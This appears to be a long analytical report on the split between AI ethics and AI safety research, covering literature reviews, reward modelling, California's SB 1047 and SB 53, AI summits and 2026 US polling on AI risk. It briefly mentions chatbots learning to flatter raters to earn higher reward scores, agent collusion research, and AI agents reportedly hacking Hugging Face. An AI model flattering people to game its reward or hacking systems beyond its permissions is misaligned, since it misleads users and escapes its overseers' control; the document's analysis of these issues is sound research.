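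Each field can also spend time rediscovering what the other already knows. The safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected include one by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes, which are tools meant to detect from a language model's internal state whether it treats a sentence as true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe might instead be detecting something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a "not". On the ethics side, Eriksson and colleagues criticized many benchmarks for not defining what they are meant to measure. Both papers warn that a test may not measure what it is supposed to, a problem that psychologists have discussed since the 1950s as construct validity. How much effort such duplication wastes is unknown, but some of it is useful because a conclusion is more believable when two groups reach it separately.

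Finally, some problems may go unexamined because neither field is responsible for them. For example, a safety team may measure how much abuse its language filter blocks while an ethics team audits a different product, leaving nobody to check whether the filter also silences people who write in a minority dialect. Weidinger and colleagues found reports that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups. Protections can also conflict mathematically. Ghazi and colleagues proved that it is harder to build a learning system that both withstands attack and protects privacy than one that does only one of these. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study these conflicts systematically and record whom they harm.

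Another candidate is the behaviour of many AI systems together. If most employers buy the same hiring model, one flaw can shut an applicant out of a whole occupation, and if most AI agents run on the same model, one trick may work on all of them. Of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own, only six dealt with such collective failures. But safety researchers already study collusion between agents without the other field, so the topic neither field covers is probably the connection with inequality.

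### Problems both fields already study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also looked for risks and remedies that appear in both literatures. The table gives four of the main ones.

| Shared problem | Typical ethics question | Typical safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can the people affected by a decision understand and challenge it? | What inside the model produces its behaviour, and can people control it? |
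| Flawed benchmarks | Does the test show whether a system treats groups fairly? | Does the test reveal weak performance, misuse or abilities nobody can control? |
| Governance | Who is liable when a system does harm? | How can rules keep a system reliable throughout its life? |
| Value alignment | Whose values should a system follow? | How can developers make it follow the values they intend? |

One of the two researchers sorted the papers into these categories by title and abstract, and nobody independently checked the sorting, so the map shows only roughly where the fields overlap.

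Interpretability is the clearest example of how the fields could help each other. Roytburg and Miller suggest that auditors looking for discrimination could use safety researchers' tools for examining a model's insides. Besides comparing men's and women's results, an auditor could then look for the feature that stands in for an applicant's sex.

Value alignment is where the fields meet most directly, both to build on each other's work and to attack it. Moral reasoning is a subject of about 31 per cent of the papers that engage closely with the other field, but of only 10 per cent of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, which trains a system on a score that stands for what people want, comes up in 25 per cent of papers that build on the other field's work, 38 per cent of those that attack it and 10 per cent of disengaged ones.

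### Whose preferences should train a model

Suppose a company is deciding how its chatbot should reply when a teenager asks about contraception. Answer A gives full medical information, while Answer B gives less and suggests talking to a parent or doctor. The company asks 1,000 people which answer they prefer, and 700 choose A.

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In a common formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. A difference of about 0.85 gives a 70 per cent chance. Developers then train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

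The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, β. If the chatbot originally gave each answer half the time, training would ideally change the odds of A to e^(d/β) to 1. With β at 1, it would give A 70 per cent of the time, in proportion to the vote. With β at 0.2, it would give A almost 99 per cent of the time. The answer that 300 people preferred would nearly vanish, although nobody had decided that the majority should always win. The scores also leave out how strongly people feel, because a rater who slightly prefers A counts as much as one who finds A deeply offensive.

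An ethics researcher would begin by asking who the 1,000 raters are. They may be contractors from a few countries, and the 300 who chose B may come mostly from one religious community. If so, a single average would not show that the groups disagree. She might interview teenagers, who have the most at stake and were probably not asked. She might also question whether the company should be deciding this, and find out where a parent or a teenager could complain.

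A safety researcher would be more likely to take the raters' judgement as the target and check whether the chatbot had learned it, using unusual questions and deliberate attempts to get round the training. Raters tend to like answers that are confident and agree with them, so the chatbot may earn higher scores by flattering people. The researcher would also worry about questions that raters can't judge, such as whether a long analysis of drug interactions is correct, because the raters' preferences are then no guide to good answers.

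Either researcher could succeed and still leave the company with a bad product. A chatbot could follow an unrepresentative panel perfectly, or learn to flatter a representative one. A joint study would recruit the panel carefully, report how satisfied each group was, and test whether the result held up under attack. Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks like this, which a model could pass only by both resisting manipulation and treating groups fairly. Such a test wouldn't settle whether 700 people should prevail over 300. Some of the confrontational papers question whether any single target can represent values people dispute, and better engineering makes that objection more pressing, because a more faithful model imposes its target more thoroughly.

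### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reason

People can support the same law for different reasons, which legal scholars call an incompletely theorised agreement. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends this kind of agreement between researchers who worry about AI's near-term effects and those who worry about its long-term effects. One precedent it cites is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different philosophies adopted. Stix and Maas think the approach suits cases where the underlying dispute won't end soon and a practical problem can't wait.

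Stix and Maas thought both groups could support limits on military AI, measures against disinformation and norms for publishing research that others might misuse. They also suggested restricting technology that lets companies or governments manipulate what people see and believe. Someone concerned with the present might want this because of surveillance and advertising, while a longtermist might fear that a future regime could use such tools to make its values permanent.

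Stix and Maas argue that a divided community has less influence because ministers come to see it as a set of competing interest groups. They cite nanotechnology as a warning. In 2003, Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in public about whether machines could assemble objects molecule by molecule, and their dispute came to stand for the whole field. Stix and Maas contrast this with the biologists who agreed on precautions for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975, and with the scientists whose united opposition to missile defences helped bring about a treaty in 1972. These examples illustrate the claim but don't test it. The biologists at Asilomar were mostly setting rules for their own laboratories, which is easier than uniting two groups who doubt each other's premises.

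Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement that leaves out the reasons for it can collapse when the technology changes and those reasons start to matter. It can also cut short an argument that would have led both sides to a better policy, or shrink to a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which everyone can accept because it requires nothing.

### Who lined up over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed, came close to being an agreement of this kind. It would have required developers to assess whether their most powerful models could cause mass casualties or enormous economic damage, and to take precautions. According to Fortune (2024), it targeted only companies spending more than $100 million on a model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill would also have created a public computing cluster to let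 more people take part in developing AI. That provision would appeal to people worried about the power of a few companies.

The bill's three sponsors had different reasons for supporting it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation behind the extinction statement, wanted to prevent catastrophes. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic power. In a release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, the group's director presented it as a way to hold "Big Tech" to account. Encode Justice, a youth group, started in 2020 by opposing a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring software, a classic subject of AI ethics. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund told KQED that people could back the bill without finding an AI takeover plausible, since criminals or foreign states might use AI to attack infrastructure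 or design biological weapons.

According to the sponsors, supporters included more than 70 academic researchers, over 120 employees of leading AI companies, the National Organization for Women, and unions representing actors, service workers and ironworkers. Most of these organisations belong to neither camp.

The opponents were just as mixed. CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, led a coalition of business groups and publicised objections from academics at nine universities or campuses, from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and from Zoe Lofgren, a senior House Democrat (CalChamber 2024). Lofgren complained that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected proven ones such as discrimination. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who wanted a narrower bill on "specific near-term harms". So people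 who opposed the bill because of the burden it put on AI developers used an argument that ethics researchers had made for years.

AI companies were also divided over the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after legislators made changes it had asked for. The Nation (2024) pointed out that the heads of some companies opposing the bill had themselves warned of extinction and called for regulation.

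Alex Hanna of DAIR made the clearest objection from AI ethics, telling KQED that legislators had concentrated too much on existential risk and that she would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations. In the same session, legislators gutted and then shelved AB 2930, which would have required developers to assess their systems for discrimination and send the results to the state's civil rights department. The legislature therefore passed the bill about catastrophe and dropped the one about bias, which is consistent with her complaint, but AB 2930 might have failed even without the other bill.

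Knowing someone's camp would have helped predict the positions of safety organisations and Hanna, but not those of the companies, unions or computer scientists. Silence is harder to interpret, because an ethics organisation that never wrote to the legislature may have disliked the bill, lacked the staff to study it or been working on AB 2930.

The coalition survived the veto. In 2025 Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored a successor, SB 53, with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded support from civil society, labour, safety groups and Anthropic, and listed concessions that included a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill that September. People with different reasons had therefore agreed on something specific enough to become law, as Stix and Maas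 hoped, though its terms were weaker than those of the vetoed bill. It is a better example of joint campaigning than of joint research, because groups can endorse a bill without learning from each other.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large summits on AI, and the word "safety" disappeared from the title after the first.

| Place and date | Title | Official themes |
|---|---|---|
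| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | People, planet and progress |

Before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred trade unions, charities and campaigners wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They objected that the event was closed and gave a few companies a large role, while the workers and communities most affected by AI had almost none. Their examples of AI's effects included software that dismisses workers or refuses loans. Kamala Harris, then vice-president of the United States, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. If a faulty algorithm takes away an old man's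 health insurance, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

The agenda then widened roughly as these critics had asked. The Seoul meeting added inclusivity but kept a strong focus on safety, and sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The Paris summit covered jobs, culture and the environment, and safety became one topic among many. This time people on the safety side complained, and Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. In New Delhi, one of seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

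Ethics researchers gained less from the change than the titles suggest. About sixty countries signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but it was not binding, and the United States and Britain refused to sign. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. Much of the attention that had moved away from extinction went to investment and national security, which neither community had asked for.

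Roytburg and Miller see the same division in international documents. They write that safety reports have largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's ethics recommendation contains little about catastrophe. Their example of a report that neglects bias is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments at Bletchley commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chaired. It is a poor example, because the 2025 edition has sections on bias, jobs, privacy and the environment.

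### Attempts to redraw the boundary

Other proposals would change how people define the subject. Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller harms wear society down until it can't recover from a shock. Manipulation might erode trust while surveillance weakens opposition and job losses destabilise the economy. A financial crisis or cyberattack that a healthy society would have survived could then do permanent damage.

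In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor use the idea to describe gradual institutional decay. For example, chatbots send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines do, which speeds up the decline of journalism. They point out that people get used to such damage because it happens slowly and everywhere.

The idea of accumulative risk gives ethics and safety researchers a reason to study the same events. However, its proponents would have to show that the harms build on one another and that the damage would be permanent, since societies have recovered from long periods of decay. The idea may also irritate the ethics researchers it is meant to attract, who can reasonably say that a wrongful arrest matters because of what it does to the person arrested, whether or not it contributes to a collapse.

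In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue against defining AI safety in terms of existential risk. They say this definition may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, persuade the public that safety is only about doomsday, and turn people who doubt the doomsday forecasts against useful precautions. They would prefer to treat AI safety as a branch of the safety engineering that already covers aircraft and medicines.

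To support this, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched databases in November 2023 and narrowed 2,783 papers to 383. The most common subject was noise and outliers, meaning errors or odd cases in data that can mislead a system. Only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. This is good evidence that many researchers do safety work without mentioning extinction, but weaker evidence about the community that calls itself AI safety, because they searched for words such as "robust" and left out that community's forums. The three drawbacks are also predictions about how people will react, which a review of papers can't test.

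The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to bring people from both sides together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the summit there. Roytburg and Miller praise it but note that its call for papers still puts safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. They want it to offer joint tracks and doctoral training that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. Separate tracks may only be a convenient way to match papers with reviewers, but people in different tracks can attend the same conference for years without being in the same session. The association is too young for anyone to know whether it has changed who works with whom.

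### The case for staying apart

The simplest argument against this bridging is that learning the other field's literature leaves researchers less time to specialise in their own. None of the 59 bridging papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found dealt with robustness to attack, compared with about a fifth of disengaged papers. Methods for making systems fairer were also less common in bridging papers, although that difference could be due to chance. Papers about both fields tend to discuss values and governance, so if everyone wrote them, fewer people would develop technical methods.

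Separate groups can also correct each other. Safety researchers took the possibility of very capable systems seriously when many ethics researchers were dismissing language models. Ethics researchers asked who profited from larger models while some in the safety community were building them. If the two groups had shared funders, reviewers and assumptions, they might have made the same mistakes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging the divide, accept this argument. They recommend joint work on particular problems and leave open whether anyone should try to unite the two communities or their philosophies.

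People in both fields have reason to fear being absorbed. Donors give far more to AI safety than to work on present harms, so an ethics researcher may expect to become the junior partner and to see her subject become a minor part of someone else's grant application. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people can adopt the other side's concerns as cover without changing what they do. In 2023, Emily Bender objected to the word "schism" because it implies that the two were once a single field. Safety researchers worry that a definition of safety broad enough to include every faulty product will let companies and governments claim credit for safety while ignoring loss of control.

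These objections are stronger against merging the fields than against co-operating on a shared problem. The problem in the contraception example requires two kinds of expertise, but the experts don't have to agree about extinction. Research on how to stop a warehouse robot from dropping boxes probably requires only one kind of expertise.

### A broad or a narrow safety movement

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that safety advocates may not get what they want without a broader base of support. It describes a March protest outside Anthropic's office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. An AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd and a banner about saving jobs. The real signs had slogans such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH", which would mean little to most passers-by.

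Some advocates of a broad coalition argue that it makes no political difference whether language models are parrots or nearly superintelligent, because the same few companies would be responsible for the harm. This argument is persuasive when the demand is for independent inspections or slower development. It is less persuasive for open models, which anyone can download and run. Some researchers want open models because users would otherwise depend on a company that can change its plans, while others fear that criminals will remove the safeguards. People who distrust OpenAI can therefore still disagree about open models.

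A narrow movement can keep its demands clear and stay focused on catastrophe, while a broad one has more members but may have to use its influence on causes that some of them consider minor. Narayanan and Kapoor raise another difficulty with breadth. They think AI mostly makes existing dangers worse, so they object when people relabel problems such as biological weapons as AI safety problems and then look for the solution in alignment. On that view, better preparation for pandemics would do more good than a better-aligned chatbot, and the experts to recruit are in public health.

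Money could soon make the question more urgent. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects some newly rich employees of AI companies to spend heavily on safety politics. He thinks only a handful of organisations in Washington are ready to use the money, that most of them use similar tactics, and that concentrated, visible spending would provoke a backlash. He wants donors to build a wider range of groups that can reach candidates of both parties, though he warns that existing organisations have every incentive to protect their own position. Such groups would broaden the movement politically but would not necessarily bring in anyone who works on bias.

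## How voters divide over AI risks

Campaigners who want a broad movement need people who fear uncontrollable AI to work with people who fear for their jobs. That would be hard if the two fears belonged to opposing groups of voters. American polls offer a way to test this, because pollsters usually report answers by party. If existential risk and present harms were rival causes among voters, the party more worried about extinction would be less worried about inequality or unemployment.

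### Which party worries more about what

In October 2026 ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans about possible consequences of the growth of AI. The table gives the percentage who saw a "high risk" of each, as reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Consequence | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap in points |
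|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% | 13 |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% | 30 |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% | 16 |

Democrats worry more than Republicans about all three risks, and independents fall in between. The party more worried about extinction is therefore also more worried about inequality, the opposite of what would be expected if people with these two concerns formed rival camps. Majorities of both parties also saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs (65 per cent of all adults) and hack secure computer systems (73 per cent).

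Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. According to The Pulse of NH's reprint of the article, Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults from a panel it recruits by random sampling, between 9 and 13 October. The margin of error is 2 percentage points for the whole sample and 2.8 points for several questions that only half the sample answered. Margins for each party are larger. If Democrats and Republicans each made up 30 per cent of a half sample, the margin for the difference between them would be about seven points. The smallest gap in the table is nearly twice that.

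Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about both risks, but the gap was 30 points on inequality and only 16 on extinction. Many Democrats probably worry about inequality whatever its cause, so the question about AI and inequality may partly measure an older disagreement between the parties. Income seems to matter less than party, since similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality.

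Republicans were also more hopeful about AI's benefits. Among them, 42 per cent saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier, compared with 29 per cent of Democrats, and they were more likely to expect the US to dominate the technology. While 51 per cent of Republicans called AI good for society, 63 per cent of Democrats called it bad. A general liking or dislike of AI could push someone's answers about every risk in the same direction. Respondents also rated the risks rather than ranking them, so their answers don't show which risk they would put first.

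### Other polls from the same autumn

A poll by The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC came closer to asking about priorities. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both, so the main aim of AI safety and a typical present-harm cause both have bipartisan support.

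The parties disagreed more about what to weigh against those aims. Republicans were more likely to attach great importance to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to attach it to limiting environmental harm. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. So the parties mainly dispute how much to give up for caution. Wanting to beat China gives a Republican no particular reason to prefer work on extinction risk to work on biased software.

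Even on the environment, Democrats and Republicans differ only in degree. Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). In the ABC poll, 81 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their own community. Some opponents may care more about noise or electricity bills than about pollution.

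In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent said the reverse, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but the September poll had only 1,277 respondents, so the rise could be due to chance. In October, another Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 62 per cent saw a risk to humanity's future, about the same as in August 2025, despite the resignations and hacking incidents in between.

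Two YouGov polls taken within a week of each other in September seem to conflict on whether views of AI follow party lines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults with a margin of error of 2.5 points, concludes that they do not follow them closely. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", against 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. The most likely explanation is that the parties disagree more about how serious the danger is than about whether it exists.

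Polls on extinction fit that explanation. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would lead to human extinction, with little difference between the parties. ABC counted only people who saw a high risk and found a 16-point partisan gap. Both results can be right if many Republicans consider the risk moderate and many Democrats consider it high.

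The share of Americans who say they fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is asked. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", but someone can be concerned about a possibility while thinking it remote. YouGov also worried that such questions took the danger for granted. In another 2023 poll, it therefore asked how likely AI was to end humanity, listed AI beside eight other possible causes, and asked only those who had not called the outcome impossible how concerned they were.

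### Whether the same people hold both worries

Party averages can't show whether the people who fear extinction also fear inequality. Statisticians call the assumption that a pattern among groups also holds among the people in them the ecological fallacy. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction and 66 per cent saw a high risk of inequality. At least 6 per cent must have seen both, because the two figures add up to 106, but the two groups could otherwise be separate. At most 40 per cent saw both, which would mean that everyone who feared extinction also feared inequality. Among Republicans, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 24 per cent.

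Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each person's answers. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, a 2025 study of American attitudes, combined eight concerns about particular uses of AI into one scale, including a medical robot recommending cancer treatment, the loss of one's own job and fraudulent AI phone calls that trick people into giving up personal information. The scale's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, was .87, which implies an average correlation of about .46 between pairs of concerns. People worried about one of these uses therefore tended to worry about the others. The scale covers applications of AI, so it is weaker evidence about fears of extinction.

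Clearer Thinking, a website that studies psychology and decision-making, asked people about 16 AI concerns, including job losses and plagiarism. It used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying tendencies that could explain many answers. One factor was strongly dominant, which suggests that people's general level of worry about AI explains much of what they say about particular dangers.

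Voters distinguish between kinds of AI risk. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked American registered voters and AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. The study grouped scenarios whose ratings had correlations above 0.5 and found four clusters in the impact ratings, broadly similar for voters and experts. Ratings in different clusters could still be correlated, but more weakly. The voters also thought existential risks were more likely than the experts did, so concern about extinction isn't confined to the AI safety community.

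European evidence is consistent with this. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a survey that included questions about EU rules to compare people who saw AI mainly as a risk with people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Among those who saw a risk, concerns about different subjects were tightly connected, and attitudes seemed more closely tied to ideology and emotion. The study doesn't test American party divisions, but it suggests that worries about AI are linked to one another outside the United States too.

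In the CBS poll, too, people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told The Associated Press that his main concern about AI was that people, including him, would lose their jobs. He could imagine self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He then brought up the killer robots in *Terminator* and said he didn't know where AI would end up.

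Talking Points Memo, by contrast, argues that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are distinct, even though both are directed at AI. It reports no correlation between the two, but the point is reasonable, since a farmer may oppose a data centre because of its water use without having any opinion about superintelligence.

Correlations between these worries may also arise because anxious people rate every danger highly or bored respondents tick the same box all the way down a page. But neither habit would mean that concern about one risk reduces concern about another, and the University of Zurich's experiments on headlines found no consistent sign that reading about extinction reduced concern about present harms. ABC and its partners could provide better evidence with little extra work by publishing, for each party, the share of respondents who saw a high risk of both extinction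 and inequality.

### Why so many worried people rank AI low

Concern about AI is widespread, but the issue's salience is low. Political scientists use "salience" for the importance people give an issue compared with other issues, for instance when they choose a candidate. A person can be very worried about AI and still rarely think about it.

The polling company Gallup has long asked Americans an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country. Through the summer of 2026, no more than 1 per cent gave an answer that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology" (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI, and the figure may understate concern about AI's effects, because someone afraid of losing her job to a chatbot might answer "unemployment", which Gallup would count as an economic problem.

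The best comparison of voters' concern about AI with the priority they give it comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026 for The Argument, a political magazine. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought AI-caused extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

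Those figures imply that about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. So roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of everyone else. The published percentages are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or zero. Believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have little effect on whether someone ranks it as a leading issue. "Don't care" in the title is too strong, because a voter can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first.

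The distraction argument applies less to voters if few of them rank AI highly for any reason, because fear of extinction and fear of inequality then draw little attention from each other. Voters mostly put subjects unrelated to AI ahead of both. Institutions with a fixed budget for AI may still have to choose between the two concerns.

Jain thinks AI stays low on voters' list of priorities because most of them haven't yet seen its effects in their own lives. Voters in the survey opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already encounter AI most. Jain compares the issue to abortion, where polls showed that ending the constitutional right was unpopular but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court acted in 2022. AI could become a priority for voters just as quickly after a disaster, in which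 case the low figures from 2026 would be a poor forecast.

When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. These results give campaigners a reason to focus on jobs, but they don't measure how large the dangers are.

Salience seems to be low elsewhere too. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) collected answers in 107 countries and territories, where people most often named the economy, work, governance and safety. Rethink Priorities cites surveys by the group ERO in which respondents named risks in their own words, and about 7 per cent of Americans and 11 per cent of Dutch people mentioned AI. Those shares are higher than in Gallup's American series partly because ERO asked about risks, while Gallup asks about every kind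 of national problem.

### The party gap since 2023

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In Pew Research Center surveys from both 2021 and 2023, they were about 15 points more likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Tech Brew, 2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, as the Republican share had fallen by nine points since 2023 while Democratic concern had grown.

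The parties started out with similar views on extinction. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported in August that 75 per cent of Democratic and 78 per cent of Republican voters in a YouGov poll thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. As late as December 2025, a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters found that more than four in ten members of each party expected AI to widen the income gap. But the same poll found that the share of Democrats who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 10 points in two years, compared with 7 points among all voters.

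The difference between the parties was still small in early June 2026, when YouGov (2026) found that majorities in both said AI was advancing too quickly. The autumn polls show much larger gaps.

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten human existence | 75% | 78% | WIOD |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | Tech Brew |
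| December 2025 | AI will increase income inequality | Over 40% | Over 40% | Fox News |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| September 2026 | Risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| October 2026 | High risk of greater inequality | 66% | 36% | ABC News |
| October 2026 | High risk of extinction | 40% | 24% | ABC News |

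Almost every row uses a different question, so subtracting one gap from another would give a false measure of change. The two questions about speed are the most alike, with party gaps of about 5 and 25 points, but different organisations asked them, with different samples and wording. The contrast over inequality is also weaker than it looks, because a Republican may expect AI to widen the income gap a little without considering that a "high risk".

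Still, several pollsters found Democrats well ahead in the space of a few weeks, and no earlier poll in the table shows nearly as large a difference. The change is probably real, though its size is uncertain. It may have happened mostly over the summer and early autumn, when AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump dismissed their warnings.

One plausible cause is that people worry less about a technology when their own party is in charge of it. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, and less worried in 2026, under a Republican one. A lasting difference in values would not easily explain this reversal. But a few surveys can't rule out other causes, such as Republicans' growing familiarity with AI or Democrats' distrust of the executives who support Trump. Polls from countries where a left-wing government promotes AI would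 help test this explanation. If it is right, right-wing voters there should be more worried than left-wing voters.

Neither party has won most voters' trust on AI. In April 2026 Americans were roughly evenly split over which party they trusted more on the issue, and by October Democrats led 26 per cent to 19. Both times, about half trusted neither. Republicans also disagree among themselves. In the October ABC poll, 80 per cent of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49 per cent of other Republicans. Fifty-four per cent of all Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate the technology.

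## Whether the division has hardened in public debate

Most voters give AI little thought, so polls are poor evidence about the people who argue about it in public. In the autumn of 2026, campaigners, critics, politicians and journalists had their biggest quarrel since 2023. That quarrel could have hardened the division by making the two communities' priorities differ more, by making their members dislike each other more, or by aligning each community with a political party.

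### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes a post in which Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

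VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that Amodei and others had given similar warnings for years. Yet Coxon's post had 142 million views within about a day and a half. Washington was already nervous because OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face that summer. Until then the public had complained mostly about lost jobs, deepfakes, electricity bills and data centres. By the next afternoon Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, was talking of a race to build "a death machine". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that AI needed guardrails.

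Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published a long essay asking his own industry to slow down. He promised independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems and asked competitors to do the same. Sam Altman agreed within an hour, and Elon Musk soon joined them, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

| | 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
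|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Future of Life Institute, Geoffrey Hinton, Center for AI Safety | Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Dario Amodei |
| Main demands | A six-month pause in training the largest models | Slower development; from Bernie Sanders, a ban on superintelligence |
| Heads of AI companies | Most stayed off the pause letter, but several signed a statement on extinction | Amodei, Altman and Musk backed a slowdown |
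| Critics in AI ethics | The warnings hype AI and ignore harm to real people | The warnings hype AI and help companies escape liability |
| American president | Biden issued an order covering bias, fraud and jobs | Trump dismissed the warnings, then signed voluntary standards with the companies |

Press coverage has also changed. About a decade ago, when few others took them seriously, the writer Mark O'Connell interviewed people who feared existential risk from AI. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) now finds their ideas in headlines in The New York Times and the Financial Times. He was never persuaded by them, and he has a separate, more ordinary grievance against Anthropic, which owes him several thousand dollars from its $1.5 billion settlement with authors over their books.

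### How the critics answered

In an interview with Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru said that company heads market faulty and unreliable systems as superintelligent, and lobby to police themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. A month later she told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI*, that warnings of existential risk carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thought the companies had stepped up this talk to sell shares to the public and win defence contracts.

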